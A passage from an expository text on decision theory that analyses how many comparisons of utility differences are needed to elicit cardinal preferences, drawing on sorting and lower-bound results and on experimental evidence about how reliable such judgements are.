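This sum equals C(n + 1, 4). We can prove this by numbering the consequences from 1 (best) to n (worst). Each remaining question compares having a instead of b with having c instead of d, where a < b ≤ c < d, and b = c if the question involves only three consequences. Adding 1 to both c and d gives four different numbers between 1 and n + 1, in increasing order. Subtracting 1 from the two largest recovers the original question, so each choice of four numbers from 1 to n + 1 corresponds to exactly one question. For instance,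 the first question about the job offers has the numbers 1, 2, 2, 3, which become 1, 2, 3, 4.

For ten consequences, C(11, 4) = 330. This is a third of 990, because only one of the three comparisons remains for each set of three or four consequences.

The list contains no further duplicates. The ranking doesn't settle any of the 330 questions, because the steps covered by either exchange could be large while all the others are tiny. No two questions always have matching answers, either. Each question compares a different pair of runs of steps, so we can choose step sizes that make one question an exact tie but not the other. A very small change to those steps then tips the tied question either way without affecting the other answer.

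If the person is indifferent between some consequences, those consequences have the same utility, so any one of them can stand in for the others in every comparison. A questioner can keep one from each group of equals and apply the formula to this shorter list. If ten consequences form seven such groups, C(8, 4) = 70 questions remain.

### How fast the shortened list grows

The table shows each stage of the reduction next to the number of ordinal pairs.

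| Consequences | Ordinal pairs | Full cardinal list | Improvements only | Without nested comparisons | Without overlapping comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | n(n − 1)/2 | n²(n² − 1)/2 | 3 × C(n + 1, 4) | C(n, 3) + 2 × C(n, 4) | C(n + 1, 4) |
| 4 | 6 | 120 | 15 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 15 | 630 | 105 | 50 | 35 |
| 9 | 36 | 3,240 | 630 | 336 | 210 |
| 10 | 45 | 4,950 | 990 | 540 | 330 |
| 20 | 190 | 79,800 | 17,955 | 10,830 | 5,985 |

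With four offers, the shortened cardinal list has one question fewer than the list of ordinal pairs. With ten consequences it is more than seven times as long, and with twenty more than thirty times as long. Adding an eleventh consequence to a list of ten adds 10 ordinal pairs and 165 comparisons of differences.

At ten seconds an answer, 330 questions take 55 minutes and 5,985 take nearly seventeen hours. Some comparisons are much quicker. Knoblauch and Maloney report that an observer needs only 10 to 12 minutes for 330 judgements about scatterplots, or about two seconds each. (Their main design compares only disjoint pairs drawn from 11 scatterplots, which also gives C(11, 4) = 330 comparisons. Adding the 165 comparisons that involve three scatterplots would bring the total to 495, or C(12, 4).) But two seconds is unlikely to be enough to imagine two changes of job and compare them.

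The full count is exactly 12n/(n − 2) times the shortened one. This ratio is 24 for four consequences and 15 for ten, and it approaches 12 as n grows. For large n, almost all the questions on the full list involve four different consequences. The ranking implies the answers to two thirds of these, in line with Baccelli's count. The other third contains each question in four equivalent forms, since the questioner can reverse both exchanges, move a term across the inequality, or do both. Only one in four of that third needs to be asked, which leaves about a twelfth of the full list.

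The full list grows roughly as n⁴/2 and the shortened list roughly as n⁴/24, so shortening it divides the number of questions by about twelve but leaves it of order n⁴. These inferences could not have lowered the order, because each works within a single set of three or four consequences. Every set of four still needs its own question, and the number of such sets is of order n⁴.

Combining the answers to several questions can save more questions. Five yes/no questions have 32 possible combinations of answers, but Beck and colleagues found that a ruler with four marks allows only ten. For example, if having A instead of B is a bigger improvement than having B instead of D, it must also be bigger than having B instead of C and bigger than having C instead of D. One of the two possible answers to the second question about the job offers therefore also settles the first and fifth.

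## The fewest comparisons of differences that settle the rest

Combining several answers saves far more questions on longer lists than for the four job offers. With nine consequences, the shortened list still has 210 comparisons, but if the questioner could ask any yes/no question, 30 would be enough to learn all the answers.

### Questions as cuts

With A at 1 and D at 0, the possible utilities of the four offers fill a triangle, as before. Each point in it gives the sizes of the top step from B to A, the middle step from C to B and the bottom step from D to C.

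Each of the five comparisons divides this triangle along a straight line, on which the two exchanges being compared are equally big. Two people give the same answers to all five comparisons if and only if their utilities lie in the same region between the lines. The ten combinations of answers that Beck and colleagues found therefore correspond to ten regions.

Three of the lines mark where two steps are equal. They meet at the point where all three steps equal a third and cut the triangle into six regions, one for each way of ranking the steps by size. The fourth line marks where the top step equals the other two combined, so it splits only the two regions in which the top step is the largest, adding two more. The fifth line does the same for the bottom step. No question compares the middle step with the other two combined, because no single exchange covers the top and bottom steps without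 the middle one. The total is therefore 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 regions.

Points on the lines represent people who judge some exchanges equally big. The lines cross at three points inside the triangle, which divide the lines into 12 segments. Allowing ties therefore gives 10 + 12 + 3 = 25 possible sets of answers, which matches the count in O'Bryant (2024), *A378609*.

### Four questions for four offers

A questioner can find the right region as follows.

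1. Compare the top step with the bottom step. Suppose the top step is bigger. (If the bottom step is bigger, the two swap roles in everything that follows.)
2. Compare the top step with the middle step. If the middle step is bigger, the order is middle, top, bottom, all five answers follow, and the questioner can stop.
3. If the top step is bigger, compare the middle step with the bottom step.
4. Compare the top step with the other two combined, which means comparing A instead of B with B instead of D.

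Two of the ten orders take two questions and the other eight take four. No method can guarantee fewer than four, because three yes/no answers can distinguish only eight orders. If the person may also answer "equally big", the procedure still works and takes at most four questions.

This procedure takes all four questions for the job seeker. Starting with the last question would have reduced that to two, because its answer leaves open only the comparison between the middle and bottom steps. A questioner who starts this way can still finish in four questions for everyone else.

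The same shortcut works for longer lists. Suppose each step in a list of ten offers exceeds all the lower steps combined. Eight questions can establish this, one for each step except the lowest, and their answers settle all 330 comparisons. In general, a list of n offers with this pattern needs n − 2 questions.

Anyone with strict preferences needs at least n − 2 comparisons, where n is the number of consequences. The n − 1 steps add up to 1, so the possible utilities fill a shape with n − 2 dimensions, and each comparison cuts it along a plane. Every region of this shape has at least n − 1 walls. At most one wall comes from the ranking, because only the smallest step can shrink to zero without first becoming equal to another step. Each of the other walls, of which there are at least n − 2, belongs to one comparison. Crossing one changes the answer to that comparison alone, so the questioner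 can't infer the answer from the others and has to ask.

### How many orders are possible

A strict cardinal order ranks all the exchanges by size, without ties. OEIS's *A237749* lists how many such orders are possible once the ranking of the consequences is fixed. It also identifies these orders with the Golomb rulers that Beck and colleagues counted.

| Consequences | Full cardinal list | Shortened list | Strict cardinal orders | With ties allowed | Information bound (strict) |
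|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 120 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 4 |
| 5 | 300 | 15 | 114 | 477 | 7 |
| 6 | 630 | 35 | 2,608 | 18,403 | 12 |
| 7 | 1,176 | 70 | 107,498 | not listed | 17 |
| 8 | 2,016 | 126 | 7,325,650 | not listed | 23 |
| 9 | 3,240 | 210 | 771,505,180 | not listed | 30 |

Antti Laaksonen computed the last two counts of strict orders with a program described on a University of Helsinki page (2019). The program builds each order from the largest exchange down. Whenever several exchanges could come next, it picks one and records that the others are smaller. It checks whether any positive steps satisfy all the recorded inequalities, and abandons the order if none do.

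For nine consequences, the base-2 logarithm of the number of orders is about 29.5. The ranking adds about 18.5 bits, since nine consequences have 362,880 possible rankings. The answers to all 3,240 questions on the full list therefore carry about 48 bits in total, compared with 3,240 bits if the answers were independent.

### How fast the information grows

In d dimensions, m planes cut the space into at most C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + ... + C(m, d) regions. Five lines, for example, cut a plane into at most 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 regions. The job offer example has only ten because three of the lines meet at one point and several crossings fall on the edge of the triangle.

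For n consequences, there are m = C(n + 1, 4) planes, or roughly n⁴/24, in d = n − 2 dimensions. The sum above is at most (em/d) to the power d, where e is about 2.718. Since m grows as n⁴ and d as n, em/d grows as n³, so the base-2 logarithm of the number of regions is at most about 3n log2 n.

Counting the orders for all rankings at once gives a tighter limit. Without a fixed ranking, the number of planes is still of order n⁴, so by the same argument the ranking and the cardinal order together take at most about 3n log2 n bits. All n! rankings have the same number of cardinal orders, because relabelling the consequences turns one ranking into another. Dividing the total number of orders by n! removes about n log2 n bits, which leaves at most about 2n log2 n for the cardinal order.

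Adding a new best consequence to a list gives a lower limit on the number of cardinal orders. Suppose the list contains offers B, C and D, and the exchanges among them gain 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. A new offer A can be better than B by any amount, so the gain from exchanging B for A can be smaller than 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.3, between 0.3 and 0.4, or larger than 0.4. Each case gives a different cardinal order. Three offers have two cardinal orders, so four offers must have at least 2 × 4 = 8, and they actually have ten.

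In general, k consequences have k(k − 1)/2 exchanges, so the new step has k(k − 1)/2 + 1 possible places among them. Each new consequence multiplies the number of orders by at least this number. Its logarithm is about 2 log2 k, and summing over k up to n gives about 2n log2 n. So the two limits differ only by terms that grow no faster than n.

Allowing ties does not change the order of growth. *Near-optimal linear decision trees for k-SUM and related problems* (Kane, Lovett and Moran, 2017) shows that m planes through the origin divide n-dimensional space into at most (2em)ⁿ pieces, counting both regions and boundary pieces. With m of order n⁴, the logarithm of this bound is again of order n log n.

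OEIS gives no count for ten consequences, but the same arguments give lower and upper limits. The count must be at least 37 times the count for nine, or about 28.5 billion. Counting all rankings at once involves 1,035 planes and gives an upper limit of about 17.5 trillion. The information bound for ten consequences is therefore between 35 and 44 questions, compared with 330 on the shortened list.

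### Sorting the exchanges

A questioner who can only compare two exchanges at a time may need more questions than the information bound.

Even ordinary sorting takes fewer questions than going through the list. Ten consequences have 45 exchanges for the better, and binary insertion ranks these exchanges with at most 207 questions. That ranking answers all 330 comparisons. Sorting this way doesn't use anything the ranking of the consequences implies, and for n consequences it takes on the order of n² log n questions.

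In 1976, Michael Fredman showed how to use the fact that most orders of the exchanges are impossible. He proved that if m items can have only N possible orders, 2m + log2 N comparisons are enough to find the right one. His method inserts one item at a time, as binary insertion does, but it weights each place in the list by the share of the remaining orders that put the item there. Each comparison then divides the weight roughly in half, even if it divides the places unevenly.

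Moran and Yehudayoff prove in *A note on average-case sorting* that, with such weights, finding a place with share p takes at most 2 + log2(1/p) questions. If a quarter of the remaining orders put an exchange in a given place, finding that place takes at most four questions. The shares of the places found multiply to 1/N, because the N possible orders shrink to one. The logarithms therefore add up to log2 N and the constant 2s add up to 2m, so the total is at most log2 N + 2m questions.

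With n consequences, m is n(n − 1)/2 and log2 N is only of order n log n, so Fredman's total is of order n². For ten consequences it is at most 90 + 44 = 134. The 90 is the 2m term, and some term like it is hard to avoid. Moran and Yehudayoff give the example of an item that has three possible places and is almost certainly in the middle one. Learning the item's place gives almost no information, but confirming it still takes two comparisons, one with each neighbour.

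Choosing the questions by Fredman's method requires counting how many possible orders put each exchange in each place. This would be a large calculation for nine consequences, where there are 771 million orders, and it gets harder with more consequences.

### A method that needs no list of orders

Jean-Luc Lambert published an explicit method in 1992 that also takes on the order of n² questions. Part of it sorts the differences within a single set of numbers, which is the task here. The questioner divides the ranked consequences into a top half and a bottom half and proceeds as follows.

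1. Sort the exchanges within each half, using the same method on the shorter lists.
2. Merge the two sorted lists into one. Merging means repeatedly comparing the largest remaining exchange of one list with the largest of the other and removing the bigger one. Two lists with p and q items take at most p + q − 1 questions.
3. Sort the exchanges that replace a consequence from the bottom half by one from the top half. This takes no questions at all.
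4. Merge these exchanges with the list from step 2.

Step 3 requires no further questions because of the crossover rule. If the ranking does not settle a comparison of two such exchanges, the rule turns it into a comparison of an exchange within the top half with one within the bottom half, and step 2 has already put those in order.

For ten consequences, each half has five consequences and ten exchanges. Sorting those ten exchanges takes at most 11 questions. The questioner splits the five consequences into two and three, then asks one question to sort the exchanges among the three, two to place the single exchange from the pair, and up to eight for the final merge. Both halves take up to 22 questions, and merging their lists takes up to 19. Of the 25 exchanges between the halves, the one that replaces the worst consequence with the best is certain to be the biggest. The last merge therefore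 involves 24 exchanges from step 3 and 20 from step 2, and takes up to 43 questions. The total is at most 22 + 19 + 43 = 84 questions.

The ranking takes at most 22 questions, so 106 questions are enough to elicit both ordinal and cardinal preferences over ten consequences. At ten seconds an answer, that takes less than 18 minutes, compared with almost 14 hours for the full cardinal list.

| Method for the cardinal part, ten consequences | Questions (worst case) |
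|---|---|
| Full list | 4,950 |
| Shortened list | 330 |
| Binary insertion of the 45 exchanges | 207 |
| Fredman's bound | 134 |
| Lambert's recursive merging | 84 |
| Information bound | between 35 and 44 |

### Why direct comparisons can't do much better

For long lists, any method that only compares exchanges needs at least order n² comparisons. Fredman proved this for sums x + y in which x and y come from two separate sets of numbers. That result alone does not cover preferences, where all the differences come from one set of utilities. Preferences might have been easier to elicit, because fewer numbers can vary in one set of n than in two sets.

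Erickson, in *Lower Bounds for Linear Satisfiability Problems*, credits Martin Dietzfelbinger with extending the lower bound to a single set. Dietzfelbinger showed that deciding whether any two pairs among n numbers have the same sum takes on the order of n² comparisons of such sums. Comparing u(a) + u(d) with u(b) + u(c) is the same as comparing u(a) − u(b) with u(c) − u(d). A questioner who knows the whole cardinal part knows all the ties, so eliciting it takes at least as many questions as finding out whether there is a tie.

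Erickson's own theorem also covers questions about any weighted combination of up to four utilities, such as "Is having A instead of B more than three times as big an improvement as having C instead of D?" Even with such questions, the worst case stays at order n².

The proof constructs utilities with very many near-ties. Each near-tie can be made an exact tie by changing the utilities slightly, without changing the answer to any other permitted question. A questioner who skips that comparison can't tell the two cases apart. In terms of the cuts, Erickson shows that some region has on the order of n² walls, and a person in that region has to answer a question for each wall. The argument also works without ties, because crossing a wall leads to a different strict order.

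The result gives only the order of growth. The constant in Erickson's proof is too small to give a useful minimum for ten consequences, and the exact worst case for ten could be well below 84.

### Comparing differences of differences

Kane and colleagues get close to the information bound by allowing a more complicated type of question. Besides asking which of two exchanges is bigger, the questioner may ask which of two such comparisons has the larger margin. For the job offers, one such question is "Does having A instead of B beat having B instead of C by more than having B instead of C beats having C instead of D?" The person should say yes, because the first margin is 0.3 and the second is 0.2. A question of this type can involve up to eight consequences.

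On the order of n log² n questions are enough if both types are allowed. Kane and colleagues state this for sums from two sets, but their general theorem also covers differences within one set. Erickson's lower bound does not apply, because it assumes that each question involves at most four utilities.

The simplest version of the method works in rounds. The questioner picks a random sample of the comparisons that are still open, asks all of them, and ranks them by how lopsided they are. Kane and colleagues prove that a sample size proportional to n is enough for these answers to settle at least half of the open comparisons on average. Repeating this settles the whole list after a number of rounds proportional to log n, and each round takes on the order of n log n questions.

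The lopsidedness questions allow more inferences because they let the questioner add and subtract margins. If one comparison has a positive margin and a second has a bigger one, the second margin must also be positive. Longer combinations of these answers settle comparisons that direct answers would leave open.

For ten consequences, the method saves no questions. With the constants in the proof, the first sample would need more than 330 comparisons, so the questioner would simply ask the whole list. People would also have to judge margins between improvements, which is harder than comparing the improvements themselves. The result matters mainly because it shows that the order n² comes from restricting the questioner to direct comparisons, since the information in the cardinal part is of order n log n. Kane and colleagues conjecture that the remaining factor of log n can also be removed.

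### Inferences that transitivity misses

Methods that skip questions have to recognise when earlier answers settle a comparison. Transitivity alone often fails to do this. Suppose five consequences are ranked A, B, C, D, E, and the person gives two answers:

- Having A instead of B is a bigger improvement than having C instead of D.
- Having B instead of C is a bigger improvement than having D instead of E.

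Transitivity can't link these answers because they have no exchange in common. But utility differences add up along a chain, so adding the two inequalities shows that moving from C to A is a bigger improvement than moving from E to C.

In this case, the crossover rule connects the two answers. It turns the first into "A instead of C is bigger than B instead of D" and the second into "B instead of D is bigger than C instead of E". By transitivity, A instead of C is then bigger than C instead of E. It would be convenient if we could always derive everything that additivity implies from transitivity, the crossover rule and the rule for nested exchanges.

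The simple rules guarantee that some set of numbers fits a complete set of strict answers about five or fewer consequences, but not about six. njohnston.ca's *Counting the Possible Orderings of Pairwise Multiplication* studies the order of the products of positive numbers. This is the same problem, because taking logarithms turns products into sums, and comparing sums is equivalent to comparing differences. The page compares the number of orders that satisfy the simple rules with the number that some set of numbers can produce. For four and five consequences, the two counts agree, at 10 and 114. For six, 2,612 orders satisfy the rules, but only 2,608 are possible. For seven, the figures are 108,664 and 107,498.

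One of the four impossible orders shows what goes wrong. Suppose the consequences are ranked A to F and the person gives these answers:

1. A instead of B is bigger than B instead of E.
2. B instead of C is bigger than C instead of D.
3. B instead of D is bigger than D instead of E.
4. D instead of F is bigger than A instead of C.

Adding the four inequalities and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves

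u(E) − u(F) > u(C) − u(E).

So having E instead of F must be a bigger improvement than having C instead of E. A person could give the opposite answer without violating any of the simple rules, even after answering every other question. No utility function would fit those answers, so their preference system would be inconsistent even though R1 and R2 were both transitive.

### Finding inferences with a linear program

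The linear program that Jansen and colleagues use to test consistency can also find every inference of this kind. To test whether the answers so far imply that one exchange is bigger than another, the questioner adds the assumption that it is not and finds the largest margin ε by which the ranking and all the strict answers can hold. If ε is zero, no utility function fits the assumption, so the first exchange must be bigger and the questioner can skip the question. If ε is positive, the question is still open unless a second test shows that the other exchange must be bigger or that the two must be equal.

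For the six consequences above, assuming that the difference between E and F is no bigger than the difference between C and E reduces the margin to zero. By the theory of linear programming, whenever a comparison follows from earlier answers, some weighted sum of those answers and the ranking proves it. Here, all four answers have a weight of one. Other proofs may need to count an answer twice or use fractional weights.

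Kane and colleagues describe the same test geometrically. The answers so far confine the utilities to a region, and a comparison is unsettled exactly when its plane cuts through that region. If the plane misses the region, all the remaining utility functions give the same strict answer, and if it contains the whole region, they all give a tie.

A questioner can combine this test with Lambert's method by checking each comparison before asking it. The maximum for ten consequences then stays at 84 or falls. The order of questions still matters, because the test only shows which comparisons are open, and someone who asks those in a poor order may ask many that a better order would have settled.

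As with sorting, the program can detect a wrong answer only if the questioner includes some questions whose answers the earlier answers already imply.

The savings can also disappear if the person can't compare some exchanges, because "I can't say" gives the program no inequality. As with rankings, the questioner may then have to ask about every pair on the list.

### Questions and computing time

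Research on sorting usually measures computing time, which can differ from the number of questions. Chan and Zheng (2022), in *Hopcroft's Problem, Log-Star Shaving, 2D Fractional Cascading, and Decision Trees*, explain that the decision-tree measure counts only comparisons and ignores all other computation, including choosing which comparison to make next. Fredman's theorem uses this measure.

Making the computing time equally short is much harder. *Necklaces, Convolutions, and X + Y* (Bremner, Chan and colleagues, 2012) describes a simple algorithm by William Steiger and Ileana Streinu that sorts the sums from two sets with on the order of n² comparisons but takes on the order of n² log n time. The extra time goes into working out consequences of comparisons already made. Whether any algorithm can sort these sums substantially faster than n² log n is a well-known problem, which the page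 *Sort X+Y in o(n^2 log n) time* still listed as open in August 2026.

For elicitation, the number of questions matters far more than computing time. A computer can sort 45 exchanges by any of these methods in a fraction of a second, and a linear program with ten unknown utilities is also quick to solve. A person may take ten seconds over a single comparison, so it is worth doing a lot of computing to avoid one question.

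## How reliably people can compare differences

For ten consequences, 84 comparisons are enough to find the true cardinal part only if the person can make every comparison and gets each one right. Many economists have doubted that such comparisons mean anything an observer could check. People who do make them also make mistakes, mostly on the questions that matter for a complete order.

### The ordinalist objection

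Pareto noticed that a consumer might know which of two changes in a basket of goods is more satisfying, but he thought such judgements too imprecise for science. In 1934 the economist Oskar Lange tried to build a utility function on them. The economist R. G. D. Allen replied the next year that choices cannot express such comparisons, so they rest on introspection alone. If a person takes offer A over B and offer C over D, an observer learns two rankings but not which preference is stronger.

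Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, split this position into three claims: utility functions only represent preferences, preferences only put options in order, and choices only show that order. Lange gave up the second claim but kept the third. The philosopher Patrick Suppes gave up both of these claims. He and his co-authors tried to infer preference differences from three kinds of choice, and Baccelli and Mongin find only one of the three convincing.

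**Gambles.** Under expected utility, someone who prefers an equal chance of A or D to having B for certain must have u(A) − u(B) greater than u(B) − u(D). Baccelli and Mongin object that the assumptions behind expected utility are only about attitudes to gambles, so these differences don't necessarily measure how much more the person likes A than B. A person who dislikes risk could turn the gamble down and still think that going from B to A is a bigger improvement than going from D to B.

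**Choice frequencies.** If a person picks A over B more reliably than C over D, the difference between A and B may be bigger than the difference between C and D. The statistician Leonard Savage gave a counterexample. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, slightly favouring the pony, and between the pony and a better bicycle, slightly favouring the bicycle. He picks the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitating. If frequencies measured differences, the difference between the bicycles would be large, yet it would also be the sum of two small ones.

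**Exchanges.** Suppes and Muriel Winet imagined a housewife who owns a toaster and a floor waxer and can trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice is observable and directly concerns the exchanges the theory is about. Nobody would volunteer for a trade that makes them worse off, but a questioner can ask about the reverse exchange instead.

Baccelli and Mongin accept this reply, and it answers Allen. But the housewife is really choosing between two pairs of appliances, so her choice reveals a comparison of differences only if owning one appliance doesn't change the value of another. A job seeker who can't hold two jobs at once can make the trade only in imagination. In 1965 Suppes and the psychologist Duncan Luce wrote that they knew of no experiment that had measured utility differences this way.

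The objection also applies to fewer comparisons than it seems to, because the ranking alone settles the nested ones, as Baccelli pointed out. Only the comparisons that the ranking doesn't settle need further evidence.

### Why the answers should add up

Even meaningful answers can be inconsistent with one another. Köbberling (2006), in *Strength of preference and cardinal utility*, gave general conditions under which comparisons of differences yield a utility function, and showed that all earlier derivations follow from hers. In Baccelli's restatement, one condition is concatenation. If a instead of b is at least as big an improvement as c instead of d, and b instead of e is at least as big an improvement as d instead of f, then a instead of e must be at least as big an improvement as c instead of f. The earlier inference from two answers about five consequences, that A instead of C is a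 bigger improvement than C instead of E, applies this rule.

The economist Paul Samuelson complained in 1938 that there was no a priori reason why anyone's preferences should obey this "arbitrary restriction". He was right that it is a substantive assumption. If a person's preferences violate it, they are inconsistent, and using additivity to infer answers instead of asking for them then gives wrong results.

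Consistent answers don't prove that the person is subtracting utilities. Baccelli and Mongin note that if u represents the answers as differences, then e to the power u represents the same answers as ratios. For the job offers, the new values are about 2.72, 1.49, 1.11 and 1. A is then 1.82 times as good as B, and B is 1.49 times as good as D, so the ratios have the same order as the differences, 0.6 and 0.4. R2 is the same either way, so the choice between ratios and differences affects how to read the utility numbers but not how many questions to ask.

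### Introspection and gambles compared

Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, tested whether the differences in value that people feel match the utilities implied by their choices among gambles. They used answers from 47 economics students in France about sums in francs (one franc was worth about 17 US cents).

In the gamble task, one gamble paid 5,000 francs with a probability of one third and 2,000 otherwise. The other paid a larger prize with a probability of one third and only 1,000 otherwise. A computer program searched for the prize that made the two equally attractive to the student. That prize then replaced the 5,000 francs, and the program repeated the search until the student had given six amounts. Each increase in the prize makes up for the same loss of 1,000 francs, so all six increases add the same utility. This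 holds even if the student distorts probabilities, because the probability is always one third.

The introspective task involved no gambles. It started from the student's own first step, from 5,000 francs to the first amount. The aim was then to find a second amount that would be an equally strong improvement over the first, then a third, and so on.

| Step | Average amount from gambles (francs) | Average amount from introspection (francs) |
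|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 (same answer) |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the five differences was statistically significant, with p-values between 0.118 and 0.211. In both series the steps get longer towards the top, so an extra franc matters less to someone who already has more.

Agreement with gambles depends on how one analyses them. For 34 of the students, the experiment also found the sure amount they considered as good as a two-thirds chance of the top prize and 5,000 francs otherwise. The average was 13,329 francs. Expected utility gives this amount a utility of 0.67, but the gamble series assigns that utility to about 18,000 francs. Prospect theory, in which people can overweight or underweight probabilities, reduces 0.67 to 0.51 and removes the conflict. The 0.51 comes from earlier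 studies of other people.

This is the best evidence here that introspective comparisons track something that also guides choices, but it is limited. The introspective average is higher at every step after the shared first one, and by the last step it is an eighth higher. With 47 people whose answers varied widely, the test could easily miss a difference of that size. The test also compares group averages, but a questioner advising one person needs that person's answers to be right, and the analyses of individual students gave no significant results. The stakes were hypothetical, and money is easier to compare than jobs.

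When the program repeated a choice, students gave the same answer at least 92 per cent of the time in every task. If errors were independent, the error rate would be about 4 per cent at most, though some students may have remembered their earlier answer.

### Difference scaling

Psychologists who study perception have much more experience with comparisons of differences. In 2003, Laurence Maloney and Joong Nam Yang introduced maximum likelihood difference scaling, a statistical method for difference scaling, the task with pairs of scatterplots described earlier. In a variant of the task, people see three stimuli instead of two pairs and judge whether the middle one differs more from the first or the last.

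The method allows for wrong answers. In the model that Knoblauch and Maloney describe, each stimulus has a value on an internal scale, and the observer compares two differences between these values with a normally distributed random error of standard deviation σ. If the true margin between the differences is δ, the chance of a correct answer is Φ(δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A computer then finds the scale values and the σ that make the observer's answers most probable.

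The eleven scatterplots had correlations from 0 to 0.98. The lowest scale value was set to 0 and the highest to 1, which left ten numbers to estimate from 330 answers, the other nine scale values and σ. For one observer, the estimated scale was almost flat below a correlation of about 0.4 and rose steeply after that. Scatterplots with correlations of 0.1 and 0.2 look nearly the same, although their correlations differ by as much as 0.8 and 0.9 do.

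Because there are so few numbers to estimate, the observer doesn't need to judge every pair of differences. Ten stimuli allow 990 comparisons, but Maloney and Knoblauch (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling Visual Appearance*, say that a far smaller subset is enough in practice. The usual choice is the 210 comparisons between disjoint pairs, about a fifth of the total. Maloney and Yang also found that the estimated scale hardly changed when the errors didn't follow a normal distribution. Nobody has systematically studied how accurate the method is with fewer than ten stimuli, though many lists of real options are that short.

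An experiment on gloss shows that the method also works with physical objects. Six observers judged ten black surfaces that ranged from matte to very shiny. A session of 210 comparisons took 45 minutes, or about 13 seconds per comparison, because the experimenters had to swap the samples by hand. The same number takes 5 to 15 minutes on a screen. The estimated scales had a similar shape for all six observers and barely differed between viewing with one eye and with two.

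These results show that people can compare differences along one visible dimension well enough to produce a stable scale. Individual comparisons may still be wrong, since the fit averages over hundreds of answers. The simple model may also be incomplete. *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments* discusses the possibility of diminishing returns, in which small perceived differences add up to more than the perceived large difference, which would violate additivity.

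The wording of the question may also matter. Some experimenters ask which pair is more different, and others ask which is more similar. A consistent observer who picks one pair as more different would pick the other as more similar. Shi and Eskew (2023), in *Criterion effects in maximum likelihood difference scaling*, compared the two instructions and concluded that similar is not always the opposite of different. Asking people sometimes for the bigger improvement and sometimes for the smaller one may therefore produce inconsistent answers.

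### Near-ties produce most of the errors

We can apply the error model to the five questions about the job offers. No experiment has measured σ for job offers, so we will assume it is 0.2, a fifth of the distance from the worst offer to the best.

| Comparison | Gains in utility | Margin | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A instead of B, or B instead of C | 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 6.7% |
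| A instead of B, or B instead of D | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 15.9% |
| A instead of C, or C instead of D | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 | below 0.01% |
| B instead of C, or C instead of D | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 15.9% |
| A instead of B, or C instead of D | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6% |

The two questions with a margin of 0.2 account for about four fifths of the expected errors. The chance that all five answers are right is only about two in three.

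Longer lists make this much worse, because they put more exchanges in the same range. Ten consequences have 45 exchanges with utilities between 0 and 1, so the average gap between one exchange and the next biggest is less than 0.023. Even if σ were only 0.1, the chance of a wrong answer for a gap of that size would be about 41 per cent. The ranking settles some of these comparisons, and other answers settle more. But a complete cardinal part includes the order of all the exchanges, so completing it for ten consequences may require finer judgements than anyone can make.

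A wrong answer about which of two nearly equal differences is larger does little harm to the estimated utilities, because a small change in the utilities would have made the answer right. It does more harm when the questioner uses the answer to skip other questions.

### How one wrong answer spreads

In the four-question procedure for the job offers, a person might correctly say that the top step, from B to A, is bigger than the bottom step, from D to C, but then mistakenly say that the middle step, from C to B, is bigger than the top one. The procedure would stop there, because the order middle, top, bottom appears to settle every remaining comparison.

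One of the inferred answers is now wrong too. If the middle step is bigger than the top step, then getting B instead of D must be a bigger improvement than getting A instead of B, when in fact it is smaller. The questioner now has two wrong answers out of five and can't detect the errors, because some utility function fits both answers the person gave.

One redundant question could expose the slip. If asked whether getting A instead of B is a bigger improvement than getting B instead of D, the person would most likely say yes. No utility function fits both that answer and the earlier slip, and the linear program's margin would be zero. As with a cycle in a ranking, this wouldn't show which answer was wrong, so the questioner would have to ask again or estimate the most probable utilities from all the answers, as in difference scaling.

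The procedures with the fewest questions are therefore the most vulnerable to wrong answers. If each of the 84 answers for ten consequences had an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, all of them would be right only about once in 75 attempts. Asking more of the 330 questions on the shortened list produces more errors, but it also lets the questioner detect them and overrule them with other answers.

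Errors spread differently when each answer becomes part of the next question, as in the experiment with francs. Suppose a student's utility is proportional to money and the first gamble answer is 300 francs too high. If the student makes no further errors, the later gamble answers are also 300 francs too high, because each starts from the previous amount. But in the introspective task the student matches every later step to the first one, so the error grows by another 300 francs at each step. This one error puts the two series 1,500 francs apart by the sixth amount.

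The spread between students' answers grew along both series. In the gamble task, the standard deviation rose from 1,318 francs for the first amount to 14,777 for the sixth. Errors and real differences in how much students value money both accumulate from step to step, so we cannot tell how much of this growth is error.

### What long questionnaires do to answers

Redundant questions help only if people keep answering in the same way, and Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues (2022) argue in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get* that people don't. Each further question gives more information, but respondents also learn shortcuts that suit the questionnaire and may have little to do with how they decide elsewhere.

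The researchers first looked for such shortcuts by having 300 people choose 32 times between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. The last 16 questions repeated the first 16 with slightly different amounts. The sums and delays were hidden in boxes that opened when people moved the mouse pointer over them, so the researchers could see what people looked at. People opened an average of 8.9 boxes on the first question and 4.9 on the last. They also increasingly compared one feature at a time, such as the two sums, instead of weighing up each option as a whole.

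The shortcuts people used depended on the format. When the screen showed delays in hours instead of days, people increasingly compared the delays, and they chose the later sum less often throughout.

Two further studies tested whether more answers led to better predictions. In the larger one, 1,308 people answered 20 adaptively chosen questions about money now or later. The researchers estimated each person's patience after each question and used each estimate to predict the person's choices in 12 separate but similar questions. Predictions were best after nine questions for one measure of patience and after seven for another, and got worse after that. Predictions of self-reported habits, such as smoking and flossing, stopped improving after about six questions but didn't clearly get worse. The smaller study found a similar plateau for the credit scores of 417 people.

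Adaptive questioning might explain part of the decline, because its questions get harder. Once a program has a rough estimate of someone's preferences, the informative questions compare options that the person likes almost equally. Li and colleagues therefore ran the same kind of analysis on an eye-tracking experiment with a fixed list of questions. Its 70 participants made 20 choices among four laptops that differed in six features. The share of the information they looked at fell from 77 to 61 per cent.

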